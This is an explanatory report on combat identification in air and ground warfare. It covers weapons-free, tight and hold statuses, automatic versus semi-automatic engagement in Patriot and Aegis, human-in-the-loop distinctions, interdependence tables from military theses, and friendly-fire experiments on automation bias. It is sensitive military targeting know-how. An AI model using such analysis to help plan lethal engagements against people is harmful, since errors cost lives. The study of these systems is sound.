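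The U.S. Air Force normally prefers electronic identification methods when they are available, because it considers them the fastest and most reliable. It describes visual and procedural methods as less practical but sometimes necessary. It also wants several systems to carry identification data, so that losing one system does not leave every crew without the data.

Procedural identification is simplest in places where nobody has a good reason to be. The civil aviation authority has prohibited flights around two US Navy submarine bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington state. According to the US Air Force, this reduces low flights over the bases and makes a potentially hostile aircraft easier to spot. An aircraft that enters the prohibited airspace alerts the security force, which then follows planned procedures. The intrusion alone doesn't show that the pilot is hostile, since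 a lost private pilot would set off the same alert.

U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine, as summarised in the service's counterair publication, separates three levels of identification. The first is whether the track is friend, foe or neutral, the second is the type of platform, and the third is the target's intent. They need not be settled in that order. A radar-signature classifier helps mainly with the second level, and the two earlier examples of shared aircraft types show why a confident identification of the type can leave open whether the aircraft is friend, foe or neutral. If a commander requires evidence of intent before a declaration, such a classifier cannot provide it.

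The criteria also determine how much judgement is left to the officer who declares the identity. If the rule is "no valid reply, outside every safe corridor and faster than a set speed", software could check every condition. A rule of "hostile intent" requires somebody to interpret what the aircraft is doing. The officer might have the same formal authority under either rule, but would mostly be confirming a calculation under the first.

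### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders also control firing with a *weapons control status*, which sets the general conditions under which crews may shoot. There are three:

| Status | What a crew may fire at | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | Evidence that the target is a friend |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | Evidence that the target is an enemy |
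| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The attack itself, or the order |

"Weapons free" is the most permissive weapons control status and "weapons hold" the most restrictive. Every status is subject to the rules of engagement, so weapons free does not entitle a crew to shoot at an aircraft they recognise as an airliner. It also does not require anyone to fire.

The area commander, or a qualified regional or sector commander, can delegate authority over weapons control status down to the tactical level. The U.S. Air Force lists this status with two other tools: air defence warnings, which indicate to units how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, which direct how units handle engagements.

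Self-defence is allowed under every status. It covers a direct attack or the threat of one, and the special instructions for an operation normally specify whether it also covers defending others. A patrol under weapons hold could therefore be allowed to fire at an aircraft attacking it but not at one attacking a tanker nearby.

### The silent aircraft under two statuses

In the running example, the patrol has two conflicting reports about the silent aircraft, and the officer with identification authority has left the track at "unknown".

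A weapons-free status would permit the patrol to fire, because nobody has positively identified the aircraft as a friend. The only evidence that it is friendly is the report of a returning friendly aircraft. If a radar plane has followed that aircraft continuously and can match it to this track, the officer may be able to declare it a friend, and the patrol must then hold fire. If the report is only that a friendly aircraft is due in the area, it may not be enough.

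Under weapons tight, the patrol may not fire at the same aircraft on the same evidence, because "unknown" does not meet the requirement for a hostile identification. The combined estimate from the previous section, which put the probability of an enemy at 0.52, does not meet it either. The patrol could fire on that estimate only if the commander's criteria allowed a hostile declaration at that level and the officer made one. Meanwhile, the patrol can ask for another source, or move closer if someone with commit authority sends it.

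The status also affects which of an agent's mistakes are most dangerous. Under weapons free, a friend depends on being recognised as one, so the worst failure is a missed reply or a position report attached to the wrong track. Under weapons tight, the worst failure for a friend is a false hostile identification, and a missed reply does less harm on its own. A commander could not judge from overall accuracy alone which status the agent is safe to support.

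In the earlier traffic of 60 friendly military aircraft, 35 airliners and 5 hostile aircraft, a crew under weapons free that relied on the query alone would be free to attack about 42.5 silent contacts, of which 38 would be friends or airliners. A commander would therefore be reckless to set weapons free in busy civilian airspace without other ways to recognise airliners.

Weapons tight protects friends and airliners only as well as the criteria for "hostile" do. If the commander accepted a flag from the earlier 95 per cent classifier as sufficient, about 9.5 contacts would be open to attack, half of them wrongly. If the two kinds of error are independent, requiring both a flag and silence would reduce this to about 6.2, of which 1.9, almost a third, would be friends or airliners. The patrol would also lose the right to fire at about 0.7 of the 5 hostile aircraft.

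Together, the flag and the silence are about 43 times as likely from a hostile contact as from any other. Ralston's method, which heavily penalizes calling a friend hostile, required a ratio of 171 for this traffic. A commander who adopted his weighting would need at least one more independent source of evidence, such as the outside confirmation that US pilots needed in the Gulf War.

### What "autonomous" means in air defence

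Air defenders used the word "autonomous" long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. In their traditional usage, *autonomous operation* begins when a unit loses all contact with higher command. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. The people in the unit still make the decisions, using their usual equipment.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word in this sense when they describe one duty of the fire control officer, who advises air defence commanders on how the rules of engagement can limit "autonomous Army ADA units" (air defence artillery units). In *Counterair Operations*, the U.S. Air Force uses it in another sense when it notes that some weapon systems "retain an autonomous CID capability", meaning that they can identify contacts without relying on the wider network.

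In the traditional sense, an "autonomous" battery is one operating without contact with headquarters, whether or not a human makes the decision to fire. The crew of such a battery can still order every launch by hand, while the computer of a battery in constant contact with headquarters can launch missiles without waiting for the operator.

Losing contact does make software more influential, though. The isolated crew no longer receives the radar plane's reports or the fire control officer's warnings, so it relies more on its own radar and classifier. Its commander, who now has more authority, also has less information for checking the software's output.

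### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

In an automated air defence system, the operating mode determines whether a launch needs a person to act. Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence missile, has two engagement modes. In the semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks targets, ranks them by threat and recommends which to engage, but the operator must order each engagement. In the automatic mode, the computer engages targets that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it. The automatic mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for a decision and are unlikely to be confused with airliners if the radar has classified them correctly. Patriot batteries nevertheless shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

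Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, offers a wider range of settings. Its crew can control engagements by hand or automate progressively more of the steps. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at any track that matches conditions the crew entered beforehand, such as speed, height, direction and identity, though the crew can still intervene.

The choice between semi-automatic and automatic modes partly determines which error follows when the operator does nothing. In a semi-automatic mode, an operator who is distracted, unsure or overloaded does not fire, so a real attacker may get through. In an automatic mode, the same operator lets the engagement go ahead, so a friend mislabeled as hostile may die.

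The mode and the weapons control status are separate settings. The status limits which targets a crew may engage, and the mode determines who or what starts the engagement. If a missile battery were watching the silent aircraft, and its crew had set the computer's criteria to match the status, the combinations would work like this:

| Status, with the track "unknown" | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
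|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | The operator may order a launch, and inaction prevents one | The system launches unless the operator stops it |
| Weapons tight | The operator may not order a launch | The system does not launch while the track stays "unknown" |

Under weapons tight with the automatic mode, the silent aircraft's safety depends entirely on its label. Suppose another report of an enemy type arrives, the software mistakenly attaches it to this aircraft's track, and the automatic criteria change "unknown" to "hostile". The system may then launch without anyone having considered the new identity. The officers who approved the criteria and allowed the mode have in effect declared every matching track hostile in advance.

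People often describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to "the loop". The Washington Times (2024) gives Israel's Iron Dome as an example of a human in the loop, because the system detects rockets and predicts their paths but a person decides whether to launch an interceptor. It gives some US Navy systems as examples of a human on the loop, because they can use force without human input but a person can override them.

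An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the labels for military AI are still ambiguous in both meaning and use. It describes a person in the loop as someone asked to "approve or veto" every significant action. If that person doesn't respond, a system that requires approval won't launch, but one that allows only a veto will. A commander who reads that a system "keeps a human in the loop" would therefore still need to ask what it does when the human gives no answer. The article also describes a third position, "near the loop", for systems in which people move in or out as circumstances require.

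### Doctrine on artificial intelligence

Newer doctrine has begun to cover AI directly. The U.S. Air Force issued Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, on artificial intelligence, in 2025 and still included it in its doctrine list of 20 April 2026. According to the same list, the service now exercises command through "centralized command", "distributed control" and "decentralized execution". Distributed control is an addition to the older pairing of centralised control with decentralised execution, and it suits a force that expects to lose contact with its headquarters. The latest edition of NATO's *AJP-3.3*, dated February 2026, also revised its command relationships throughout.

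The air defence doctrine assigns authority to posts and does not grade the people or machines that help them. Neither *Point Defense of Air Bases* nor the provisions on air defence commanders in *JP 3-01* and *Counterair Operations* contain anything like the four assistance levels. They mention levels of other things, such as command, threat and identification detail, but none of these rates how well a person or machine can do a task. The closest they come is requiring that anyone who receives a regional or sector commander's authority be trained and designated for it. That requirement applies to people and has two outcomes, qualified or not.

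A designer who uses the assistance scale therefore has to record authority separately and keep the record current. Suppose the radar centre holds identification authority at the start of a mission and the sector commander takes it back when airliners enter the area. The classifier's ratings do not change, but the person who has to judge its output now sits in another headquarters, perhaps with a different display and without the sensor readings the centre had. The software has to send the officer making the declaration the evidence as well as the label.

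## How published studies divide the work

A master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, cleared for public release in 2023, applied interdependence analysis to air-to-air identification. It compared fighter aircrew with the software agents that support them. Aircrew must take in a broad range of information and make rapid decisions with serious consequences, while keeping track of the wider situation and doing their other jobs in the cockpit. According to the thesis, existing agents cover only a very narrow part of this work and are poorly suited to teaming with people.

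The thesis's analysis supported the view that the orient step of Boyd's loop, in which aircrew make sense of what the sensors have collected, matters most for improving the reliability or efficiency of identification. "Reliability" and "efficiency" are also the assistance scale's terms for its two optional kinds of help. If the thesis uses them in that sense, its finding is about help that aircrew don't need but would benefit from.

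The finding is plausible, though it depends partly on how one divides the loop. Orienting covers the friendly-status check, the enemy-status check and correlation, so it has more places where help could matter than any other step. The evidence consists of an analyst's ratings and a model, and the abstract reports no trial in which aircrew identified aircraft more accurately. The modelling covered existing system architectures and added subjective logic to make the output of several agents easier for the crew to observe. The thesis recommended more research on that technique.

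The abstract gives these conclusions but not the task rows or colours behind them, so the ratings in the next table are illustrative. They are based on the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence.

### An illustrative allocation

Suppose a fighter crew is trying to identify an aircraft too far away to see. The crew has a radar, an IFF interrogator, a classifier with a fixed library and an "unknown" output, and software that correlates reports. It also has a voice radio and a data link that brings in tracks and position reports from other units. The commander has adopted the three tests from the Gulf War for a "hostile" declaration: no friendly reply, a positive hostile indication and support from an outside source. A match with an enemy aircraft type counts as the positive indication.

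The numbers are assistance levels. At level 2, a supporter's help could improve reliability. At level 3, the task requires that help, and at level 4, the supporter cannot help.

| Task | Agents perform | Crew supports | Crew performs | Agents support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: detect and track every aircraft in radar range | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Friendly-status check: find any evidence that the contact is a friend | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
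| Enemy-status check, type: name the type if the library lists it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Enemy-status check, allegiance and intent: judge whose aircraft it is and what it is doing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation: put each report on the right track and combine them | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Declaration: work out whether the track meets all three tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In sensing, software can process every radar echo but misses some faint aircraft and reports some false contacts. The crew can sometimes recognise a false contact or point the radar for a longer look. Without the software, they could find a few aircraft but could not search the whole sky.

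In the friendly-status check, the agents can send queries and match position reports, but they will miss a friend whose transponder and data link have both failed. The crew may know that a tanker is running late, or can call the aircraft by voice, but they need the equipment to send an encrypted query.

The type row covers only listed types, so the classifier's errors here are reliability problems. The crew can discount a reading taken from a bad angle, but at this range they cannot identify the type without the classifier.

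Software can supply the type, point of origin and track history, but somebody has to interpret them to judge allegiance and intent. The crew can do that but will sometimes be wrong. A reminder that the track began at a friendly airfield could prevent some of those errors.

*Correlation.* The crew might know that a report is out of date, but could hardly reconstruct an hour of crossing tracks from memory.

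*Declaration.* Either the operator or the software agent can apply three written tests, and either can notice when the other has skipped one. The rating does not determine who holds identification authority.

A designer reading this table would probably assign sensing, the friendly-status check, type recognition and correlation to the agents, and the allegiance judgment and declaration to the crew. In this arrangement, both ratings in every pair are 2, so help is optional but would reduce errors. This resembles the thesis's emphasis on reliability, but the ratings are invented, so they cannot confirm its finding.

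### When the data link fails

The next table covers a case in which the crew loses the data link, and later the voice radio too. The agents remain the performers throughout, and each cell gives their rating followed by the crew's rating as supporter.

| Task | Link and voice | Voice only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Friendly-status check | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
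| Type | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Allegiance and intent | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Correlation | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Declaration | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 |

The software now needs the crew's help with correlation because it has a report of a returning friendly aircraft but can no longer update that aircraft's position. The crew has to ask for the position by voice radio and enter it. Once the voice radio also fails, the software can still sort the fighter's own radar reports, but nobody can help it place the report of the friendly aircraft, so this division of work is no longer viable.

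Declaration moves for a similar reason. Without the link, the agents can check only two of the three tests, and the crew has to get the outside confirmation by voice. With no radio at all, neither the agents nor the crew can complete the third test, so the track has to stay "unknown", which protects the aircraft under weapons tight but not under weapons free.

The friendly-status check stays at 2 without the link, even though it performs much worse. The earlier traffic included 60 friendly military aircraft, 95 per cent of which reply to the query. If position reports independently reach the patrol from 80 per cent of the 60, the agents with the link fail to recognise an average of 0.6 friendly aircraft, because an aircraft is missed only if it fails both checks. Without the link, they fail to recognise an average of 3, five times as many, but the colour stays the same.

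A numerical requirement, such as "recognise at least 98 per cent of friendly military aircraft", would show that the agents pass with the link, at 99 per cent, but fail without it, at 95 per cent. Tai's suggestion of adding a specification to each capacity is therefore even more important for a table that people use during a mission than for one that engineers use at a desk.

### On the loop for the parts, in the loop for the decision

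For the same cockpit problem, Couch and Miller propose that the pilot be "on the loop" for the sensors, the fusion of their readings, and the software's recommendation, but "in the loop" for the final identification.

Some published work defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" more strictly than most writers do. Under these definitions, a person in the loop takes part in every phase of the decision, works in parallel with the agent, and may choose between their own conclusion and the agent's. Someone who only presses "approve" would not qualify. A person on the loop can still intervene, but may see only some of the inputs and need not form their own view.

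Couch and Miller split the work because a person can need seconds or minutes to complete an observe-orient-decide-act loop, and an agent could finish far sooner. They conclude that AI cannot speed up a single decision while a person stays in the loop. They therefore treat identification as several decisions, let the agents run quickly through the lower-level ones, and keep the pilot fully involved in the last.

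Once agents compare the reports, making them faster saves little time, because the pilot still has to decide on an identity. In a hypothetical case, a pilot needs 40 seconds to compare the reports by hand and 15 seconds to decide, or 55 seconds in all. If agents do the comparison in 2 seconds, the total falls to 17 seconds. Making the agents ten times faster would reduce it only to 15.2 seconds.

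If six contacts arrived together, the pilot's decisions alone would take 90 seconds, and the last contact might be within missile range before the pilot assessed it. The pilot would nominally also be supervising the sensors and the fusion during that time, but someone concentrating on one aircraft's identity is unlikely to notice that the software has just attached a report to the wrong track elsewhere on the display.

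This proposal is in tension with the thesis's emphasis on orienting, because fusion and much of the checking belong to that step, yet Couch and Miller have the pilot only supervise them. A pilot who sees only a recommended label has no independent way to reach the final decision, and so is "in the loop" in name only. The allocation therefore depends on their sensor-by-sensor display, which would let the pilot do some orienting before deciding. How much orienting a pilot could do in 15 seconds is an open question.

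Michael Miller also supervised the 2023 thesis and co-wrote the experiment on air battle managers by Peterson and colleagues. The three projects share methods and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey of subject-matter experts in which one respondent disliked the idea of supervising from on the loop and would always prefer to be in the loop. Another wanted a human component in every decision about weapons, navigation or anything else that could injure or kill. That requirement would rule out more than Couch and Miller intend to, because a wrongly fused track can contribute to a death even if a person makes the final identification.

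### A robot in a Marine fire team

The Air Force abstract leaves out the task rows, but two theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School include such rows for identification on the ground. Both theses belong to a Marine Corps research programme, Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration, which aims to build robots that work alongside Marines without adding to their mental load.

Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, studied a four-member fire team, with a ground robot replacing the automatic rifleman, in the moments after possible contact with an enemy. Their tables treat the robot, the team leader and an ordinary Marine in turn as the performer, because the same information leads to different behaviour when it comes from the leader.

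The team first decides whether it has met an enemy. Wilcox and Chenoweth divide this decision into sensing, recognising and deciding. Sensing has rows for hearing, sight, smell, touch and "other sensors", such as thermal cameras. Recognising has one row for separating possible enemies from friends and three for matching what the team has noticed to what it already knows. Those three cover signals such as lights or radio emissions, physical cues such as posture, and sounds such as gunfire. They call this matching "correlation", but it is closer to the enemy-status check than to deciding which reports belong to one track.

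The robot does best in the sensing rows. Wilcox and Chenoweth expect that it could hear a wider range of sounds than a person, see heat that a Marine cannot, and feel the vibration of an approaching vehicle. They rate it as able to recognise posture and sound, but with less than 100 per cent reliability. Other team members can help by confirming or rejecting its match. This is much the same division as in the cockpit table, with the machine better at collecting evidence and the people better at interpreting it.

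The requirements follow from the rows:

| Task | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Marines can count on the robot to report anything unusual, and the robot can direct them towards it |
| Separating enemies from friends | Members can see where their teammates are, report possible enemies and ask one another for confirmation |
| Recognising signals, posture and sounds | Members can see where the performer is aiming, expect a report and ask for confirmation |

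The aiming requirement is a good example of a simple way to provide observability. Marines already take the direction of a teammate's rifle as a sign of a possible threat, so a robot that turns its weapon towards a suspicious figure shows them where to look without sending a message. It could also alarm them about a harmless figure if they assume that a machine aims only at enemies.

Wilcox and Chenoweth also warn against sending Marines everything the robot senses. A continuous stream would add to the mental load the programme is supposed to reduce, so the robot has to pass on only what is relevant to the enemy. Processing the data on board keeps it safer but needs more computing power and energy. Sending it elsewhere for processing makes the team dependent on a radio link that an enemy might read, alter or block.

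The table omits much of the difficulty of combat identification. Wilcox and Chenoweth assume that the team can already locate its own members, for example by satellite positioning or radio tags, which removes most of the friendly-status check. Such a system would not identify a neighbouring unit that lacked the same tags. The table also has no row for recognising civilians. A farmer carrying a long tool has no tag, and the remaining rows cover only signs of an enemy. A designer building software from these requirements would need to add a row for civilians.

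The ratings also rest on generous assumptions about both sides. Wilcox and Chenoweth rated a future robot with assumed capabilities against a human team whose training had overcome its weaknesses. They still concluded that replacing a Marine with a robot built with 2017 technology would make the team less capable. One of their alternatives was to add the robot as a fifth member, which would give the team the robot's sensors without removing a person. Machine recognition has improved a great deal since then, so their judgement on the robot is out of date, but the rows and requirements are still usable.

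### Changing the allocation during a mission

The fire-team tables also show how quickly the value of a supporter can change. Wilcox and Chenoweth analysed the same recognition tasks in three situations from Marine Corps doctrine. In an *observation of the enemy*, the team has seen the enemy but the enemy has not seen it. In a *meeting engagement*, the two forces meet unexpectedly. In an *ambush*, the enemy attacks by surprise from a concealed position.

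The team has the most time when it is only observing, and members can ask one another to confirm what they think they have seen. A meeting engagement leaves some time for this, but an ambush leaves none. Wilcox and Chenoweth judged that no member could help another to recognise an ambush, so each has to identify it alone and signal it to the rest. Everyone has the same eyes, ears and sensors as in the other situations, but the supporters' ratings fall to "cannot provide assistance" because help would arrive too late.

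A robot that usually recognises gunfire correctly might therefore be acceptable during an observation, when a Marine can correct it, but dangerous during an ambush, when nobody can. The arrangement would have to be chosen before the shooting starts, because there would be no time to discuss it afterwards. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the fighter crew to catch its errors loses that protection if a missile is seconds away, even though every radio still works.

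Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, makes such decisions part of the mission plan. His team consists of a Marine, an air robot and a ground robot on a reconnaissance task. In the first rows of his table, the team identifies its members, calibrates the system and sets the initial level of autonomy. The requirements include instructions for what happens if the Marine loses contact with the robots, and for changing the level of autonomy partway through. Coactive design arose partly from dissatisfaction with levels of autonomy, but their use here suggests that commanders still want a simple setting they can change quickly.

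The next rows follow the format of a Marine Corps order. The leader enters the area of operations, the expected enemy, the friendly forces whose presence or fire might affect the team, and the mission. These entries affect identification because a robot that does not know about a friendly patrol on its route may mistake it for a threat. Wilcox and Chenoweth similarly write that the robot needs some stored picture or sound of what the enemy might be like before it can recognise one.

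With three possible performers, each capacity has three alternatives and nine cells to rate. Zach added grey to mark cells that do not apply. His example is "resolve airspace", which means keeping the air robot clear of other aircraft. Only the air robot can perform this, and the ground robot cannot help, so seven of the nine cells are grey. That leaves the designer one relationship to study, between the air robot and the Marine. A table for identification would probably have fewer grey cells, because several team members may each hold some of the evidence about the same contact.

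More broadly, Zach argues that a table with several workable alternatives makes a team more resilient, because if one path through the tasks fails, the team can take another. In the cockpit, the voice radio gave the crew another path to outside confirmation after the data link failed. Writing down that path in advance could also define the software's tasks, which would be to mark every outside report with its age, stop proposing "hostile", and ask the crew for the missing confirmation.

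*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) expects interdependence, which gives people more ways to help, to improve their awareness of the situation and their ability to detect an agent's false alarms and misses. But it warns that the extra work can exceed the time available. It describes a "rogue" team, in which an agent intrudes so much that the person's workload becomes too high, and an "incompetent" team, in which the person makes poor decisions given how reliable the agent is. Software that sent the crew ten questions at once when a link was lost would risk creating a rogue team in order to avoid an incompetent one.

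Reallocating tasks without warning can confuse the crew. Experts surveyed for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* wanted autonomous teammates to accept guidance as conditions and priorities change, and listed surprising or confusing actions among the things that damage an agent's credibility. If an agent took over correlation or handed it back without telling the crew, they could be unsure who was doing it. This is a reason to prefer a few changes that the crew has agreed to and practised, rather than software that continually reassigns tasks.

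### A live table for air battle managers

Peterson and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the ratings change. The participants were air battle managers, who direct military aircraft, and their task was to assign aircraft to parts of a mission. They did not have to identify unknown contacts, so the experiment provides evidence about the table as an aid but little about identification.

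Eight recent graduates of the US Air Force's introductory course took part. They averaged five months' experience since the course, and none had worked on an operational mission. Peterson and colleagues gave the table to half of them, chosen at random. All eight had the usual information, including the mission's objectives, a map, the positions of friendly and known enemy aircraft, and each friendly aircraft's fuel, weapons and current assignment.

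The table was a spreadsheet with mission tasks down the side and aircraft across the top. Its colours showed the state of each aircraft's weapons and sensors. If a participant assigned an aircraft to one task, the spreadsheet greyed out any other task that fell at the same time. It also outlined the most capable aircraft in dark blue.

Each session lasted about 90 minutes over a video call, with an experimenter playing the air commander. Participants worked through three scenarios of ten updates each and explained their thinking aloud. Peterson and colleagues compared the participants' choices with those of an experienced air battle manager and counted four kinds of error: choosing a less suitable aircraft, failing to use aircraft together properly, lacking necessary knowledge, and acting on a false assumption. The unaided group made more errors of each kind across the three scenarios combined,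 and more errors overall in each scenario.

The first scenario was an attack on a defended target that was vulnerable for only a limited time. None of the four unaided participants completed it. Three had aborted the mission by the ninth update, and at the tenth update the fourth could not find a suitable aircraft to assess the damage. The paper then says that all four members of the control group succeeded, which contradicts its own account. The comparison makes sense only if the four who succeeded were those with the table.

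Scenario two was a precision strike on a moving target, with a risk to civilians that varied along its route. All eight participants did well until the last update, when the commander told them that bad weather had hidden the target from every aircraft. Three of the four without the table left aircraft circling in dangerous weather, while all four with it made the decision the expert recommended. Peterson and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the participants' knowledge of how weather affects each aircraft. The table gave the other four that information when they needed it.

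The third scenario, the defence of an airfield against a growing number of enemy aircraft, produced the most errors. Participants with the table quickly recognised which aircraft could fight others in the air. Most of those without it hesitated and made false assumptions about where the enemy was and what their own aircraft's weapons could do.

With eight people, chance could explain some of these results. If the table had no effect and three of the eight were going to make the weather error anyway, all three would be in the unaided group about 7 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in scenario one. If four of the eight were going to succeed regardless, all four would be in the aided group 1 time in 70, or 1.4 per cent of the time. But that calculation relies on correcting the mislabelled sentence, and the same eight people took part in every scenario,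 so the results do not count as three separate experiments.

It is also unclear which part of the aid reduced errors. The spreadsheet displayed the ratings, prevented double bookings and recommended an aircraft, and any of these could have helped. A participant who always chose the aircraft outlined in dark blue might have scored well without thinking about interdependence. Testing a version with the colours but no recommendation would help show whether participants were thinking about interdependence or just following the recommendation. This matters for identification because someone who just follows a highlighted label has not checked that it is right.

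Participants said that seeing the relationships change improved their awareness of the situation and helped them understand how one urgent decision affected competing tasks. An equivalent display for a fighter crew would turn the classifier's cell yellow when the contact moved to an angle missing from its library, or the correlation cell orange when the data link failed. This idea would be easy to test. Peterson and colleagues recommend studies with more complex scenarios, several participants working together and, potentially, artificial agents as team members.

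### Strike aircraft and failures of coordination

Later military work has applied the same kind of analysis to aircraft that both find and attack targets. In a 2022 Naval Postgraduate School project, Drake and colleagues studied a planned Marine Corps aircraft that takes off vertically and launches drones in flight. Its missions include reconnaissance, electronic warfare, relaying communications and striking ground targets. The project combined interdependence analysis with *model-based systems engineering*, in which engineers describe a system in linked digital models instead of separate documents. This could help with outdated ratings, since a change to a sensor or radio in the model could prompt the designer to review every row that depends on it.

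In reconnaissance and strike missions, the identification tasks sit close to the decision to fire. The drone that finds a vehicle, the software that identifies it and the pilot who releases a weapon may all belong to one small team, and they are less separated than they would be in an air defence network. A table of such a team's tasks would need separate rows for finding the vehicle, identifying it, declaring it hostile and attacking it, because a good rating for "strike the target" could otherwise hide a poor rating for identifying it.

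Another Air Force thesis, Pennington's *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, starts from accidents rather than abilities. It examines how a piloted fighter and its uncrewed "loyal wingman" coordinate. Pennington extended a safety technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to identify how poor coordination could lead decision-makers to each make a decision that results in a loss. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, from which Pennington derived 83 points for designers to consider.

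Suppose the pilot and the wingman can both send an IFF query to the silent aircraft. Both would be rated well for the task, and the overlap would look like a strength. But the pilot may assume that the wingman has sent the query, while the wingman's software leaves it to the pilot. The display then shows no reply, and both treat the silence as evidence although nobody has sent a query. A hazard analysis is designed to find that failure. An interdependence table would reveal it only if the designer had added a row for knowing whether anyone has sent the query.

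## How people use automated identification under pressure

A designer who gives a supporter the rating "assistance could improve reliability" assumes the supporter will catch the performer's mistakes. Most of the illustrative cockpit table depended on that assumption. A supporter who makes the same mistakes as the performer, or who approves whatever the screen shows, adds a step without removing any errors.

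### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose an agent wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-hostile contacts as hostile, and a person reviews every flag before anyone acts on it. The error rate after review is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong flags the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong flags, 1 per cent of non-hostile contacts are still flagged. With the same software and procedure, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent leaves 4 per cent flagged.

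Reviewers catch fewer wrong flags when they have less time. If the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-hostile contacts as hostile, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong flags they examine, but has time to examine only half of them, catches 40 per cent overall. That leaves 3 per cent of non-hostile contacts wrongly flagged.

The share of an agent's errors that a reviewer catches also depends on whether the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose half of the agent's wrong flags come from bad radar angles, which a pilot notices 90 per cent of the time. The other half come from a friendly squadron that flies the enemy's type of aircraft, and the pilot, who hasn't heard about the squadron, catches only 10 per cent of these. The overall catch rate is 50 per cent, but a training exercise that included only bad radar angles would give a rate of 90 per cent.

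Reviewers also reject correct flags. A reviewer who rejected half of the wrong flags and half of the correct ones would have a catch rate of 50 per cent, but tossing a coin would give the same result. Review adds information only if the person rejects a larger share of wrong flags than of correct ones.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. *Automation bias* is a form of misuse in which someone accepts a machine's output even though available evidence contradicts it. Designers who try to reduce misuse can increase disuse. Warning a crew that the classifier makes mistakes may lead them to catch more of its wrong flags, but also to ignore more of its correct ones.

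### Soldiers with a query device on their rifles

Early experiments on this problem tested simple aids. Around 2000, the US Army was developing a device that would let a soldier point a rifle at someone and send a coded query. A friendly soldier's helmet transponder would reply, and the device would report "friend". Otherwise it would report "unknown".

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, simulated the device on a live-fire range in Maryland. Twelve military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each scenario had ten enemy and five friendly targets, with a different camouflage pattern for each side. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds or until a soldier hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot enemies on sight and minimise hits on friends and non-combatants.

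Every soldier fired with no aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with one that recognised three of the five and called the other two "unknown". Kogler told them beforehand which they had. They repeated all three conditions in goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. Adding up Kogler's results for each soldier gives these totals, out of 60 friendly targets per cell:

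| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Friends shot at, 60% aid | Friends shot at, 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| All goggles (of 180) | 83 | 38 | 0 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, and the imperfect one more than halved it. Neither aid had a statistically significant effect on how many enemies the soldiers missed. Soldiers took an average of 1.9 seconds to send the query, but they first fired at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one. Kogler had expected the extra step to slow the soldiers down, and concluded that the aid's answer saved them about as much time as the query took.

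Kogler attributes the remaining friendly fire partly to misuse of the aid. The soldiers said they relied mostly on the aid when they wore the darkest goggles, and they fired when it identified a friend as "unknown".

The individual results allow a rough test of that explanation. The 60 per cent aid called 72 friends "unknown", two in each scenario, and no soldier shot at more than two friends in any of those scenarios. This is consistent with soldiers always holding fire when they heard "friend", although the results don't record which friends they shot at. The soldiers shot at 38 friends when using this aid, so they shot at no more than 53 per cent of the friends it called "unknown". Without an aid, they shot at 46 per cent of all friends.

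The comparison is similar for each pair of goggles. With the clearest, middle and darkest goggles, the soldiers shot at no more than 38, 50 and 71 per cent of the mislabelled friends, compared with 33, 37 and 68 per cent of friends when the soldiers had no aid. If they had ignored the word "unknown", they would probably have shot at about 33 of the 72 mislabelled friends instead of 38. Misuse may therefore explain about five of the mistakes, though with twelve soldiers that difference could easily be chance. The soldiers would probably have made most of the other mistakes anyway.

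The soldiers caught at least 62 per cent of the aid's errors when wearing the clearest goggles, but perhaps only 29 per cent when wearing the darkest. A designer who measured the catch rate in daylight would greatly overestimate it at dusk, even with the same aid and the same soldiers.

The soldiers adjusted to the light more than to the aid's reliability. With the aid that was 60 per cent reliable, they credited an average of 60 per cent of their decisions to their own eyesight when wearing the clearest goggles and 23 per cent when wearing the darkest. With the perfect aid, the figures were 48 and 12 per cent. The effect of the goggles was statistically significant, but the difference between the two aids was not.

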